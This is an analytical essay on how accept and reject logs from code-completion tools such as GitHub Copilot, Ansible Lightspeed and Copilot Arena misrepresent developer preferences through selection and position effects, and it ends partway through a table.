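# Selection Effects in Preference Data from Accepted and Rejected Code Completions

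## What an accepted or rejected completion records

Code completion in a programming editor offers to finish what a developer is typing. Current versions get their suggestions from large language models. The developer can press a key, usually Tab, to insert the suggested code, or reject it by cancelling it or continuing to type. The editor logs the choice, and the people who build and study these tools treat the log as preference data, meaning records taken to show that a person prefers one output to another, or to nothing.

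The log contains only suggestions that appeared on a developer's screen, and developers press Tab or keep typing for reasons that may have little to do with the suggested code. This creates a selection effect, in which the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases of interest. How much this matters depends on the path a suggestion takes to the log.

### From a pause to a Tab

In a practice exercise from the documentation of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a developer using the completion tool GitHub Copilot writes the opening line of a function that adds up a list of numbers, then presses Enter and pauses. The software gathers code from around the cursor and from other open files into a prompt and sends it to a model. JetBrains, which also makes code editors, reports in *Mellum* (2025) that processing one such request typically takes about 400 milliseconds, rising to 700 at busy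 hours. The suggestion appears at the cursor as dimmed "ghost text", which is not yet part of the file. Tab inserts all of it, other shortcuts insert only the next word or line, and Escape removes it. Typing something else also counts as a rejection, at least in the Copilot data analysed in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

The editor sends these events to the tool's maker in a timed log called telemetry. Each entry in Mozannar and colleagues' data contains a time, an event (shown, accepted or rejected), the prompt and the suggestion. The log doesn't record what the developer did between events, when they may have been checking the suggestion, looking at documentation or thinking about something unrelated.

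A pause does not always lead to a new request. According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the Copilot extension first checks whether the developer is typing the characters of a suggestion already on display, and if so, keeps showing it. Otherwise, it looks for a stored suggestion it can reuse, then for a request still in progress, and builds a new prompt only if it finds neither. A developer who types out the suggested line by hand agrees with it but never presses Tab, so a count of Tab presses misses the agreement.

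Newer tools also offer next edit suggestions, which change existing code instead of continuing it. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) defines nearby edits as those between two lines above the cursor and five below, and classes anything farther away as long-distance. Plain completion still accounts for more than 70% of the opportunities to suggest an edit.

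### Where cases drop out

Selection begins with who is in the data, before anyone types. The 535 programmers in the data of Mozannar and colleagues all worked at Microsoft and had agreed to share their usage. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,642 users of a free research extension of the same name, which shows two completions from different models and counts the accepted one as a vote for its model. The team had advertised the extension in open-source communities, and users had to switch off other completion tools first. Neither group is a random sample of the world's programmers.

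Developers can also stop the suggestions. VS Code has a snooze button that pauses all inline suggestions for five minutes per click, and settings that turn them off altogether. A developer irritated enough to use either produces no more rejections while suggestions are off, so the log is missing data from the unhappiest users after they decide they don't want suggestions.

The trigger also affects which completions are recorded. Copilot Arena waits half a second before it generates completions automatically, so someone who types a familiar loop without stopping gets no suggestion. This presumably skews the record towards places where developers hesitate. Some tools also use a small model to predict whether a request is worth making. Copilot starts no automatic requests on a network connection that VS Code treats as metered.

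*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) reports that 31% of model requests in JetBrains editors result in a displayed completion, and that developers accept 31% of the completions they are shown. Out of 1,000 requests, about 310 lead to a displayed completion and 96 to an accepted one. Developers don't react to the other 690 because they never see a completion. Some completions arrive after the developer has typed something that doesn't match them, and others fail a display filter, a rule or model that decides whether a suggestion may appear.

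The order in which a tool tries its models also matters. In the version VS Code described in November 2025, the extension asked for both a completion and a next edit suggestion, and showed the completion whenever it had one. Next edit suggestions therefore appeared only when no completion was available. In earlier experiments, Microsoft had found that developers dismiss next edit suggestions more readily than completions at the cursor. With this ordering, some of that difference could come from when the suggestions appear rather than from the suggestions themselves.

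Telemetry records whether a developer accepted or rejected a suggestion, but not whether they read it. There are also several kinds of rejection. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* separates dismissed suggestions, which the developer explicitly cancelled, from ignored ones, which the developer neither accepted nor dismissed. De Moor and colleagues draw a similar line for their cancel rate, which counts pressing Escape, clicking the mouse and moving the cursor, but not continuing to type, because an explicit cancellation is more likely to indicate frustration. But when they train their filter, they use both ignored and cancelled completions as negative examples. That may be sensible for a filter, but "reject" then covers everything from suggestions that annoyed the developer to ones the developer didn't notice.

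The last selection happens after the developer accepts a completion. A developer may insert ten lines to look at them properly and then delete nine. The Tab press looks the same whether the code is later deleted or stays in the finished program, so Microsoft also counts the accepted characters that developers have not reverted after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes.

### Accepts with and without reading

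The reading step is the hardest to observe, and it helps to write it down. For a suggestion on the screen, let $r$ be the chance that the developer reads it before acting, $a$ the chance of an accept if the developer has read it, and $b$ the chance of an accept if not. Then

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{shown}) = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

The first term covers developers who read the suggestion and accepted it. The second covers those who pressed Tab without reading it, perhaps from habit or because they planned to look at the code once it was in the file. De Moor and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers often accepted a snippet and put off checking it.

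To assess the quality of the code, we need $a$, but the log records only the overall acceptance rate, which can be the same in very different situations. A rate of 30% fits developers who read every suggestion and like 30% of them. It also fits developers who read half the suggestions, accept half of those, and accept a tenth of the ones they don't read, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. In the second case, 45 of every 70 rejected suggestions were never read. A model trained to avoid whatever led to those rejections would be learning from code that nobody had judged.

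A suggestion is examined if the developer reads it before acting, which happens with probability $r$. A position effect is a change in the left-hand side caused by moving the same suggestion elsewhere on the screen, with everything else held fixed. The move can affect any of the three quantities. People may read the top of a display first, press the easier key without reading, or read everything and still trust whatever the software puts first. Copilot Arena's users chose the top completion 86% of the time, but we cannot tell from this figure alone which of these was happening.

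Selection enters when one averages over many moments. Let $s_m$ be the chance that the tool shows something at moment $m$. The acceptance rate in a large log is then approximately

$$\frac{\sum_m s_m\,[\,r_m a_m + (1-r_m)\,b_m\,]}{\sum_m s_m}$$

so each moment counts in proportion to how likely the tool was to show anything. If a filter suppresses suggestions at moments when developers would probably decline, those moments nearly vanish from the average and the acceptance rate goes up. The model behind the tool can be writing exactly the same code as before.

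### Clicks on search results

The examination idea comes from research on web search, where companies had the same problem with clicks. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of students who were using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To test whether this was simply because Google had put the better result first, the researchers ran a second phase in which they secretly swapped the top two results for some participants. In 36 of the swapped cases, judges rated the second result more relevant. Participants clicked only the first result in 10 of these and only the second in 7. The researchers called this "trust bias". The numbers are small (they recruited 22 people for the second phase), but the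 pattern also appeared with the normal ordering.

They also found that clicks depended on what else was on offer. When they reversed the whole list, so that poor results came first, people clicked on results that were less relevant on average. Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion in an editor should likewise depend on the alternative, which may be a second suggestion or writing the line oneself.

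Two years later Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, in *Predicting Clicks*, wrote the chance of a click on a search advertisement as the chance that the user sees it, which depends on its position, times the chance that the user clicks it after seeing it. Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, credit them with this "examination hypothesis". The product is the first term of the sum above. Richardson and colleagues explicitly assumed that the chance of clicking an unseen advertisement is zero, or $b = 0$ in the notation used here. Under this assumption, every click shows that the user saw the advertisement, and one can measure how much attention each position gets by showing the same advertisement in different positions and comparing the click rates.

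Evidence from search mostly supports $b = 0$. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, perturbed the rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations of position bias. The explanation in which some users click the first result indiscriminately fitted poorly. The best explanation for the top ranks was a "cascade", in which users go down the list and leave at the first result that looks worthwhile. But clicking a link requires aiming at it, while developers can press Tab without looking and undo it just as quickly, so there is no good reason to assume $b = 0$ for code completions without checking.

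Treating $a$ as a fixed property of a suggestion in its context is another simplification that needs care. Most early click models treated the relevance of a search result this way. Srikant and colleagues tested the assumption on advertisements that users had almost certainly examined, because the users had gone on to click something lower down. Relative to expectation, an advertisement got about 2.7 times as many clicks when the user had also clicked something above it. Their explanation is that the same query can come from someone about to buy a camera or someone only reading about cameras. Two developers with identical code on their screens can also differ in intent.

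### Two tools and 1,000 moments

Selection can affect a comparison between two completion tools. Suppose each tool has the same 1,000 opportunities to make a suggestion.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moments with a suggestion | 200 | 500 |
| Accepts | 80 | 150 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 30% |
| Accepts per 1,000 moments | 80 | 150 |
| Suggestions shown but not accepted | 120 | 350 |

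Tool A has a higher acceptance rate than tool B, but developers accept nearly twice as many suggestions from B over the same stretch of work. Acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown, and the number shown depends on how often each tool offers a suggestion.

B's higher total doesn't show that it has the better model. Suppose B also showed something at all 200 of A's moments. It may have earned 80 accepts there, exactly as A did, and another 70 from the 300 moments at which A showed nothing. The two would then be equally good wherever they can be compared, and B's rate would be lower only because it also tried harder moments. Or B may have earned only 60 accepts at A's moments and 90 at the rest, which would make it worse than A where both showed something, but still ahead in total. The totals in the table are consistent with both cases, so distinguishing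 them requires looking at the moments the tools share.

Even then, someone has to decide whether 70 extra accepts are worth 230 extra suggestions that developers did not want or did not notice, because accept and reject counts do not measure how disruptive an interruption is.

### Comparisons in pairs, and what the data are for

One way around the problem of unequal moments is to show both candidates at the same moment, as Copilot Arena does. Joachims and colleagues had earlier found that clicks on search results work better as relative judgments. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, we can infer that they prefer the third to the second. In the first phase of the study, preferences inferred this way agreed with human judges about 81% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement between two judges.

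To turn such votes into a ranking, Chi and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two models' strengths. DeepSeek Coder, at the top of the leaderboard, has an estimated strength of 0.07, and GPT-4o mini, at the bottom, has −0.15, so the formula gives DeepSeek Coder a 55% chance of winning a vote between them.

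Showing developers two completions at once removes one kind of selection effect but not others. No vote is recorded when the developer accepts neither completion, which is what happens in the great majority of cases. Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes. Users were also less likely to pick either completion when the pair was slow to arrive.

The data has uses besides ranking models. Companies also use past accepts to learn which suggestions to show, as Mozannar and colleagues proposed for Copilot based on 168,000 suggestions. Some companies train the completion model itself on this data. De Moor and colleagues cite the code editor Cursor, whose Tab model learns continuously from live accepts and rejects.

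These uses need different parts of the formula. A display filter can reasonably use the whole sum $ra + (1-r)b$, because even a good suggestion is of little use to a developer who is too absorbed to read it, and hiding it does little harm. For training, the same record is misleading, because it penalizes the model for good code that nobody looked at and rewards it for whatever was on the screen when someone pressed Tab out of habit. A ranking can still be useful with many unread acceptances, provided they affect all the models equally. Once deployed, a filter or newly trained model also determines which suggestions can appear in the next log.

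## What counts as an accept: GitHub Copilot's early studies and Ansible Lightspeed

Toolmakers were counting accepted suggestions before GitHub Copilot existed. The team behind IntelliCode Compose, an earlier completion system, borrowed a term from the web and reported a "click-through rate" of 10%, meaning that developers accepted one suggestion in ten. Other teams counted how many suggestions each developer accepted per day. Both measures are based on the assumption that a tool is more useful the more it contributes to the code. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) did not find this assumption obvious, and their paper *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* compares Copilot's telemetry with what its users said about it.

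### A survey of Copilot's first users

The researchers, who all worked at GitHub, emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview who had opted in to GitHub's emails. They could match 2,047 responses, about 12% of the number emailed, to four weeks of telemetry. Respondents accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot users in general.

The survey asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". Other statements were about frustration, mental effort and the quality of the resulting code. The researchers averaged the answers into one score for perceived productivity and correlated it with dozens of usage measures.

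Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. It therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in productivity scores (0.24 squared). In a sample this large, the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but acceptance rate is a weak predictor of how productive a given person feels.

Ziegler and colleagues had expected persistence to correlate more strongly with perceived productivity. They recorded whether each accepted completion was unchanged, or "mostly unchanged" (less than 33% edited), after 30 seconds and after 2, 5 and 10 minutes. The share of a developer's accepted completions that were unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06 with perceived productivity, and the share unchanged after 10 minutes had a correlation of zero.

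Survival may still matter, because persistence is measured as a share of accepted completions, while acceptance rate is a share of all completions shown. A developer who accepts two suggestions a month and keeps both has perfect persistence but gets very little help from Copilot. When the number of completions mostly unchanged after 30 seconds is divided by the number shown, the correlation is 0.23, practically the same as for acceptance rate. So the survey gives little reason to prefer plain acceptance to a measure that also requires the code to survive.

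Perceived productivity also differs from measured output. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a small experiment in which Copilot had no measurable effect on task completion times even though participants liked it. They also note that a developer whose faulty Tab key accidentally accepted 80% of suggestions would probably not be more productive. They recommend acceptance rate for uses such as comparing incremental changes to a model, but not as the only criterion, partly because a toolmaker could raise it by cutting suggestions in half.

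Much of this caution disappeared as the result spread. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a blog post for a general audience, described a "stark difference" in acceptance between the users who reported the largest and smallest gains. That is compatible with a correlation of 0.24, which is weak by the usual conventions, but it sounds much more impressive. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, calls the correlation "strong" and names the GitHub study as one reason acceptance rate is widely used. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains also wrote in 2026 that acceptance rate "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity.

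Companies buying these tools now measure acceptance too. Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, evaluated a rollout to more than 400 developers mainly through acceptance rates and satisfaction surveys. Developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, so the suggestions they accepted were presumably shorter than average.

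### One in four accepts at Ansible Lightspeed

Ansible is a language for automating IT work such as configuring servers. When a user types a name for a task in ordinary English and presses Enter, Red Hat's Lightspeed service suggests the Ansible code for it, about six lines on average.

Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, analysed 13 months of data from 10,696 users. They measured acceptance only among the 3,910 who came back after their first day, to exclude people who were just trying out the service with toy examples. These users received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 40,938 (65.9%).

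The researchers then compared the accepted suggestions with what was later in the users' files. They count a suggestion as a "strong" accept only if

- the user accepts it,
- the user doesn't delete it afterwards,
- the user edits less than half of it, and
- the user leaves its critical parts alone.

The critical part of an Ansible task is the module name, which determines what the task does. The settings that follow depend on the module, so if the name is wrong, the rest is probably wrong too.

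| After the user pressed Tab | Suggestions | Share of first accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Less than half edited | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Less than half edited, but module name changed | 306 | 0.7% |
| Half or more edited | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted | 7,436 | 18.2% |

The top two rows meet the stricter definition and total 30,483 suggestions, or 49.1% of those shown. The other 10,455, or 25.5% of first accepts, do not meet it. Most of these were deletions.

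Sahoo and colleagues could not tell from the data why users accepted code and then deleted it. They suggest that some users found the grey text hard to review and inserted it to take a closer look, while others were experimenting with different descriptions. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the same habit among Copilot users, who may accept a suggestion to read it with the editor's colour highlighting, or accept several single lines before judging them together.

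In the Copilot survey data, the average user accepted 504 completions in four weeks, and 382 of them were still mostly unchanged after ten minutes. That 24% loss is close to Lightspeed's, but the match is partly luck because the definitions differ. The cutoff for counting an accepted completion as lost is a third edited for Copilot and half for Lightspeed.

Small studies of beginners and students have found heavier editing. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) logged 55 students in an introductory programming course. The average student edited 17.7 Tab accepts immediately and left 17.1 alone at first. The tool was designed to insert some wrong suggestions, which probably increased the editing. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues, 2025) gave Amazon's completion tool to ten computer science students. In the basic Python tasks, 237 of 613 inserted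 lines of code (39%) matched a line in the finished files. One participant accepted the comment "Write a program that prints your favorite color", wanting only the first few words, and deleted the rest. That accept saved some typing, but training a model on it as an endorsement of the whole line would be a mistake.

Strong acceptance also misclassifies some suggestions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of these they only replaced the full official name with a shorter equivalent. Strong acceptance counts those 346 as rejected even though the suggested names were correct. Heavy edits are ambiguous too, since GitHub's 2022 survey found that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. If we count all edited suggestions as accepted and exclude only deletions, Lightspeed's rate is 53.9%. The choice of editing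 rule therefore changes the rate by up to five percentage points, while deletions alone lower it by twelve.

Sahoo and colleagues also compare Lightspeed with other tools, whose published acceptance rates were between about 21% and 34%, and conclude that its rate is relatively high. I would not read much about code quality into that comparison. Lightspeed users describe a task and press Enter, which is close to requesting a suggestion, whereas most completion tools offer one unprompted whenever the developer pauses. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that people were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept suggestions they had requested. The Lightspeed figure also excludes the 63% of users who never came back, who were presumably less happy with the suggestions.

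### Rejected suggestions that helped

The opposite error occurs when a developer benefits from a suggestion without accepting it. In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), researchers watched 19 novices use Copilot to write part of a Minesweeper game. Some typed out Copilot's suggestions, often character for character, instead of pressing Tab, which the researchers called a "slow accept". One participant typed out the start of a loop this way, pressed Tab to fill in the inside, and then typed out the next loop by hand. The researchers suggest that novices may be wary of inserting large amounts of code they didn't write.

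Hutchison and colleagues built a tool that counts slow accepts. Of their 55 students, 34 made at least one, and the average was 1.3 per student. Students also left an average of 17.1 Tab accepts unchanged, so a log of Tab presses would miss about 7% of the combined total. The real share may be higher, because the tool recognised only exact matches. However, in 53 of the 71 slow accepts, the student changed the line straight after typing it.

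A toolmaker could look for slow accepts in existing logs by checking whether the text of a rejected suggestion later appears in the file. But a match shows only that the model predicted what the developer would write. It doesn't show that the suggestion helped, because the developer may have already had the line in mind and never looked at the suggestion.

Ideas that programmers take from a suggestion are harder to trace than text. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) describes 20 programmers using Copilot. One, who was writing a chat server, saw a suggestion that checked that two clients were distinct, and said they "probably wouldn't have remembered" to do so at first. The reminder was useful whether or not they accepted the suggestion. Another had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java and copied just that line from a longer suggestion in Copilot's side panel.

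De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, note that a rejected suggestion can still help, for example if it contains the function the developer was trying to remember but with the wrong arguments. When they trained a model to decide when to offer completions, they therefore counted a completion as wanted whenever the developer had explicitly requested it, even if the developer then rejected it. This rule doesn't cover unrequested completions, and nobody knows how often developers benefit from the ones they reject, since the evidence comes from watching a few dozen people.

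### Acceptance, ratings and speed

*The RealHumanEval* compares acceptance with how fast people work. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 participants, 80% of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could in a web-based editor. Some had no AI assistance, some had completions from one of three models, and some had a chat window. Assignment was random except for a group using GPT-4o in chat, which the researchers added later. Afterwards, participants rated how helpful the AI had been.

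| Model | Completions accepted | Helpfulness, out of 10 | Time per task, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.09 | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.19 | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |

The times combine completion and chat users of each model, and participants without AI took 400 seconds on average. The models rank in the same order by acceptance as by helpfulness, which fits the Copilot survey's finding that people accept more from tools they find helpful. But the order is different for speed. Someone choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would pick the smaller one, whose users were no faster than people without AI.

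According to the paper's abstract, programmers' preferences "do not correlate with their actual performance". That is too strong a conclusion to draw from three completion models, one of which did best in every column. The other two rank in opposite orders on acceptance and performance, but this reversal is also uncertain. The difference in their acceptance rates could easily be chance (p = 0.19), and so could CodeLlama-34b's advantage over no AI (p = 0.12). The best evidence that the larger CodeLlama made people faster than the smaller one comes from the chat groups, where its users were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. The experiment therefore gives a plausible example of acceptance and performance ranking models differently, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

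Participants' complaints suggest how this might happen. Among those who used CodeLlama-34b for completion and answered a question about possible improvements, 54% mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for the smaller CodeLlama and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions were even in the wrong programming language. Programmers can quickly dismiss code in the wrong language, so such suggestions could lower the acceptance rate without slowing anyone down much.

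Mozannar, Chen and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code, exactly as inserted, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which the researchers took as confirmation of their findings on speed. But these survival rates cover only accepted suggestions, and users accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions compared with 9% of CodeLlama-7b's. CodeLlama-34b's users may have accepted only the obviously correct ones, which would survive more often for that reason alone. To leave more surviving suggestions per suggestion shown, CodeLlama-34b would need a survival rate at least 1.8 times that of CodeLlama-7b.

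### Why acceptance rate is still in use

Toolmakers have good practical reasons to keep using acceptance rate. They already collect the data, each result arrives within seconds, and it comes from people doing their own work instead of a researcher's exercises. Timing people is expensive and gives imprecise results. *The RealHumanEval*, with around 25 to 35 participants per condition, estimated that people using chat worked 8.3% faster with GPT-3.5 than with CodeLlama-34b, but the confidence interval ranged from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Groups of about the same size showed a clear difference in acceptance rate between the completion versions of these models (p < 0.001).

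That sensitivity helps a team test a small change to a model while everything else stays the same, which is the use Ziegler and colleagues had in mind. It helps less when the tools being compared offer suggestions at different moments, as tools A and B did in the earlier example, or offer suggestions of different lengths.

In 2025 and 2026 toolmakers mostly kept acceptance rate and added other measures. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new model and a 20% increase in accepted and retained characters. De Moor and colleagues report acceptance rate at JetBrains, but their main measure is now the share of all typed and inserted characters that came from completion. A tool can't improve on this measure just by showing fewer suggestions to raise its acceptance rate, though the measure still counts code that the developer soon deletes.

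Acceptance rate looks no better as a guide to performance in newer research. Among the students Hutchison and colleagues studied, the rate of Tab accepts was almost uncorrelated (−0.10) with the number of tests their programs passed. Struggling students may have used Tab more.

There is also reason to doubt perceived productivity as a measure. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) summarises a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers took longer on average with AI support. De Moor and colleagues cite evaluations in which experienced developers thought they were about 20% more productive when their productivity had fallen by about 20%. These results concern AI assistance in general, and the tools have improved a great deal since, so they don't estimate the effect of code completion today. But they show that developers can misjudge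 even whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. This matters for the 2022 survey, which linked acceptance rate only to how productive developers felt.

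## Copilot Arena: how often developers take the top completion

Chi and colleagues built Copilot Arena's paired display to rank models. Because the extension randomizes which model's completion appears on top, its votes also measure how much a developer's choice depends on a completion's position on the screen.

### How the pair appears

Chi and colleagues based the display on how Git, a program for tracking versions of code, shows two versions of a file. One completion appears in a green box and the other in a blue box below it. Tab inserts the top one, Shift-Tab inserts the bottom one, and a developer who wants neither keeps typing. The extension waits until both completions are ready before showing either, so developers can't choose one just because it appeared first. They learn which models wrote the completions only after they choose one.

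Copilot Arena shows only one completion when the two are identical or when one model returns nothing. This is sensible for users, but it limits which comparisons they vote on. Models are most likely to agree where the next line is obvious, so the votes come disproportionately from places where it isn't. And when a model returns nothing because it has no good completion, no vote is recorded against it.

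Chi and colleagues don't say whether accepting a lone completion counts as a vote. In one analysis they removed identical pairs as outliers, which suggests that the data contained some. However, they also excluded comments from that analysis, so the pairs may have differed only in their comments. If lone completions count, some votes for the "top" completion involved no alternative.

### One vote for every 388 suggestions

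Copilot Arena collected 11,604 votes over three months of use. Chi and colleagues reported the same scale when they published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. The votes amount to about 0.26% of the 4.5 million suggestions. If the 4.5 million counts the two completions in each pair separately, developers voted on about 0.52% of pairs.

Both rates are low. At JetBrains, about 96 of every 1,000 model requests end in an accepted completion, nearly 19 times the higher of the two rates. This is probably partly because developers never saw many of the suggestions "served". According to Copilot Arena's *FAQ*, a completion doesn't appear if the developer has moved away from the window or if the editor's older autocomplete list is open. The paper doesn't say whether the 4.5 million includes such cases, so we can't use it to calculate an acceptance rate comparable with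 those of other tools.

The project's blog posts give very different totals. In November 2024, Chi and colleagues reported over 10,000 votes and "over 100K completions", which would be a rate of about 10%. In April 2025, they still reported "over 100K" completions, although votes had grown to 25,000, so they probably hadn't updated the completion count. The posts may count pairs that appeared on a screen, while the paper counts everything the models generated. This would reconcile the numbers, but it is a guess.

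People voted rarely, whichever denominator is used. The November post covers 27 days of votes, during which 200 to 250 people used the extension on a typical day, so active users averaged roughly one and a half to two votes per day. By comparison, respondents in GitHub's 2022 survey averaged about 25 accepts per working day. Some Copilot Arena users were presumably only trying the extension out. Others may have found two completions more trouble to read than one, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the paired display and slower responses differ from GitHub Copilot's.

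Copilot Arena records a vote only when a developer pauses, waits for both models' completions and finds one worth inserting, and developers can't vote for a tie. The votes therefore show which model's code developers chose when they accepted a completion, but not how often each model writes usable code. A model that writes unusable code half the time loses few votes if the models it is compared with also fail at those moments.

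The missing votes are not clear evidence of bad code either. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Chen, 2025), a lecture by one of the platform's creators, summarizes the feedback signal as "suggestion good" if the user accepts and "suggestion bad" if the user continues typing. Applied to the paper's totals, this rule would label more than 99% of suggestions as bad, including any that never appeared.

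### Slow pairs draw fewer votes

Speed can't give one completion in a pair an advantage over the other, but a longer wait for the slower model makes developers less likely to vote. In the workshop version of the paper, Chi and colleagues plot acceptance against waiting time, with an acceptance axis labelled in per cent that ends at 0.7. If the label is right, developers voted on even the fastest pairs less than 1% of the time.

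Developers probably resume typing before a slow pair arrives, which would explain at least some of the decline. Other causes may also contribute, because Chi and colleagues did not delay completions at random. For example, longer completions take longer to generate, and developers may be less willing to accept them whole.

To get more votes, the team changed how the extension picks pairs of models. It still picks at random, but it favours pairs expected from past data to be quick. A "temperature" setting controls how strongly it favours them. At a very high temperature every pair is equally likely, and at a low one the fastest pairs dominate. The team chose values between 5 and 10 so that every pair would still appear. Compared with picking all pairs equally often, this cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

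The resulting sample is uneven. A slow model appears less often, and developers are less likely to vote when it does. Its votes come from people who were still waiting after two or three seconds. Someone who already knows the next line will often have typed it by then, so those still waiting are more likely to be stuck, reading, or in no hurry. If some models are better at helping people who are stuck, the wait could affect the ranking even though both completions appear together.

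In the November post, the team compares the models' scores with their median response times and finds, somewhat reassuringly, that people don't necessarily prefer the faster models. The team adds that this may be partly because the extension generates completions only after the user pauses, so its users weren't typing at full speed to begin with.

### The share that goes to the top

The top completion won 82% of the votes in the November post and 86% in the paper. If position made no difference, it would have won about half, because the order is random and the code in both positions has the same average quality.

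The November post already had over 10,000 votes, and the paper has only 11,604. If the paper had added about 1,600 new votes to the old ones, the top completion's share could not have risen from 82% to 86%, even if every new vote had gone to it. So the paper must have left out some of the early votes, or the 82% was based on only part of them. Either way, the two figures don't show that users became more likely to choose the top completion over time.

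At most 28% of the votes in the paper can have been free of position effects. Because the order is random, a developer who judges both completions on their merits will choose the bottom one half the time on average, and bottom completions received 14% of the votes. At least 72% of votes therefore went to the top completion at least partly because of its position.

By the same calculation, lone completions would have to make up 72% of all votes to produce an 86% share by themselves, which seems very unlikely.

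Chi and colleagues give this result little prominence. In the main text, they say they randomised the order of the completions to remove top-bottom bias. They also report that the median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared, which they take as a sign that users "considered both completions". The 86% figure is in an appendix, with an analysis that suggests the opposite for most votes. Their ICML poster lists three key insights, none of them about position.

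### Tab, reading order or preference

Developers could favour the top completion because Tab is the easier key, because they read the top completion first and stop if it is good enough, or because they read both and still lean towards the top. Chi and colleagues tested the first explanation by comparing voting times. The median was 6 seconds for votes for the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one. They conclude that choosing the top was not automatic.

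That is right for most votes. Pressing Tab by reflex takes a second or so, and half of the votes for the top completion took at least 6 seconds. The November post also reports that most users take a few seconds. But the median gives little information about the quickest votes, and a substantial minority of votes for the top completion could still be reflexes. The ease of pressing Tab could also affect slower votes, because a developer who has read both completions and found them equally good has no reason to press two keys instead of one.

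Six seconds is also not evidence that the developer read the second completion. The clock starts when the pair appears, so it includes any time the developer spends finishing a thought or looking at other code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of over 500 Copilot Arena votes in which the median completion is 108 characters long. People read ordinary English at very roughly 240 words a minute, or 24 characters a second. At that speed, one completion of that length takes four or five seconds to read, and two take nine. Code isn't prose and programmers skim, so the close match with 6 and 9 seconds may be a coincidence. Still, 6 seconds is about what we would expect from someone who read the top completion, decided it would do and pressed Tab.

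The second part of the team's analysis supports this reading. They suspected that votes for the bottom completion took longer because developers were comparing the two, and that this would take longest when the two were hard to tell apart. They measured each pair's similarity with the Levenshtein ratio, which is based on how many single-character edits turn one text into the other. Decision time rose with similarity among votes for the bottom completion, but not among votes for the top.

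If most developers who chose the top completion had first compared both closely, similar pairs should have slowed them down too. There was no such trend, which suggests that many of them never compared the two. This doesn't prove it, because a developer may also see at a glance that two completions are nearly the same and press Tab without studying the difference. These quick decisions would offset slower ones, so the trend could disappear even if many developers looked at both.

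The times fit best with developers who read the top completion first and stop if it is good enough. This resembles the "cascade" that Craswell and Taylor found in web search. We can't tell from the times how much the easier key adds to the bias towards the top completion. Chi and colleagues randomised which model went on top, but Tab always inserted the top completion. Giving half the users the opposite keys would separate the two effects. If developers took the top completion much less often when it required Shift-Tab, the key would be responsible for much of the bias.

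Copilot Arena also lets users highlight code, describe a change in words and choose between two edited versions shown side by side. The position effect may be weaker here, because people who have just written a request are probably more willing to read two answers to it. The extension randomises left and right, so the share of votes for each side would measure the effect. Arena, the site that hosts the project's leaderboards, published results from about 3,000 of these votes in a later post but didn't report that share.

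### Two models above and below

The November post also addresses whether position affects all models equally, and gives figures for two of them. The percentages are shares of votes, so they exclude cases where developers accepted neither completion.

| Model | Won when on top | Won when below | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
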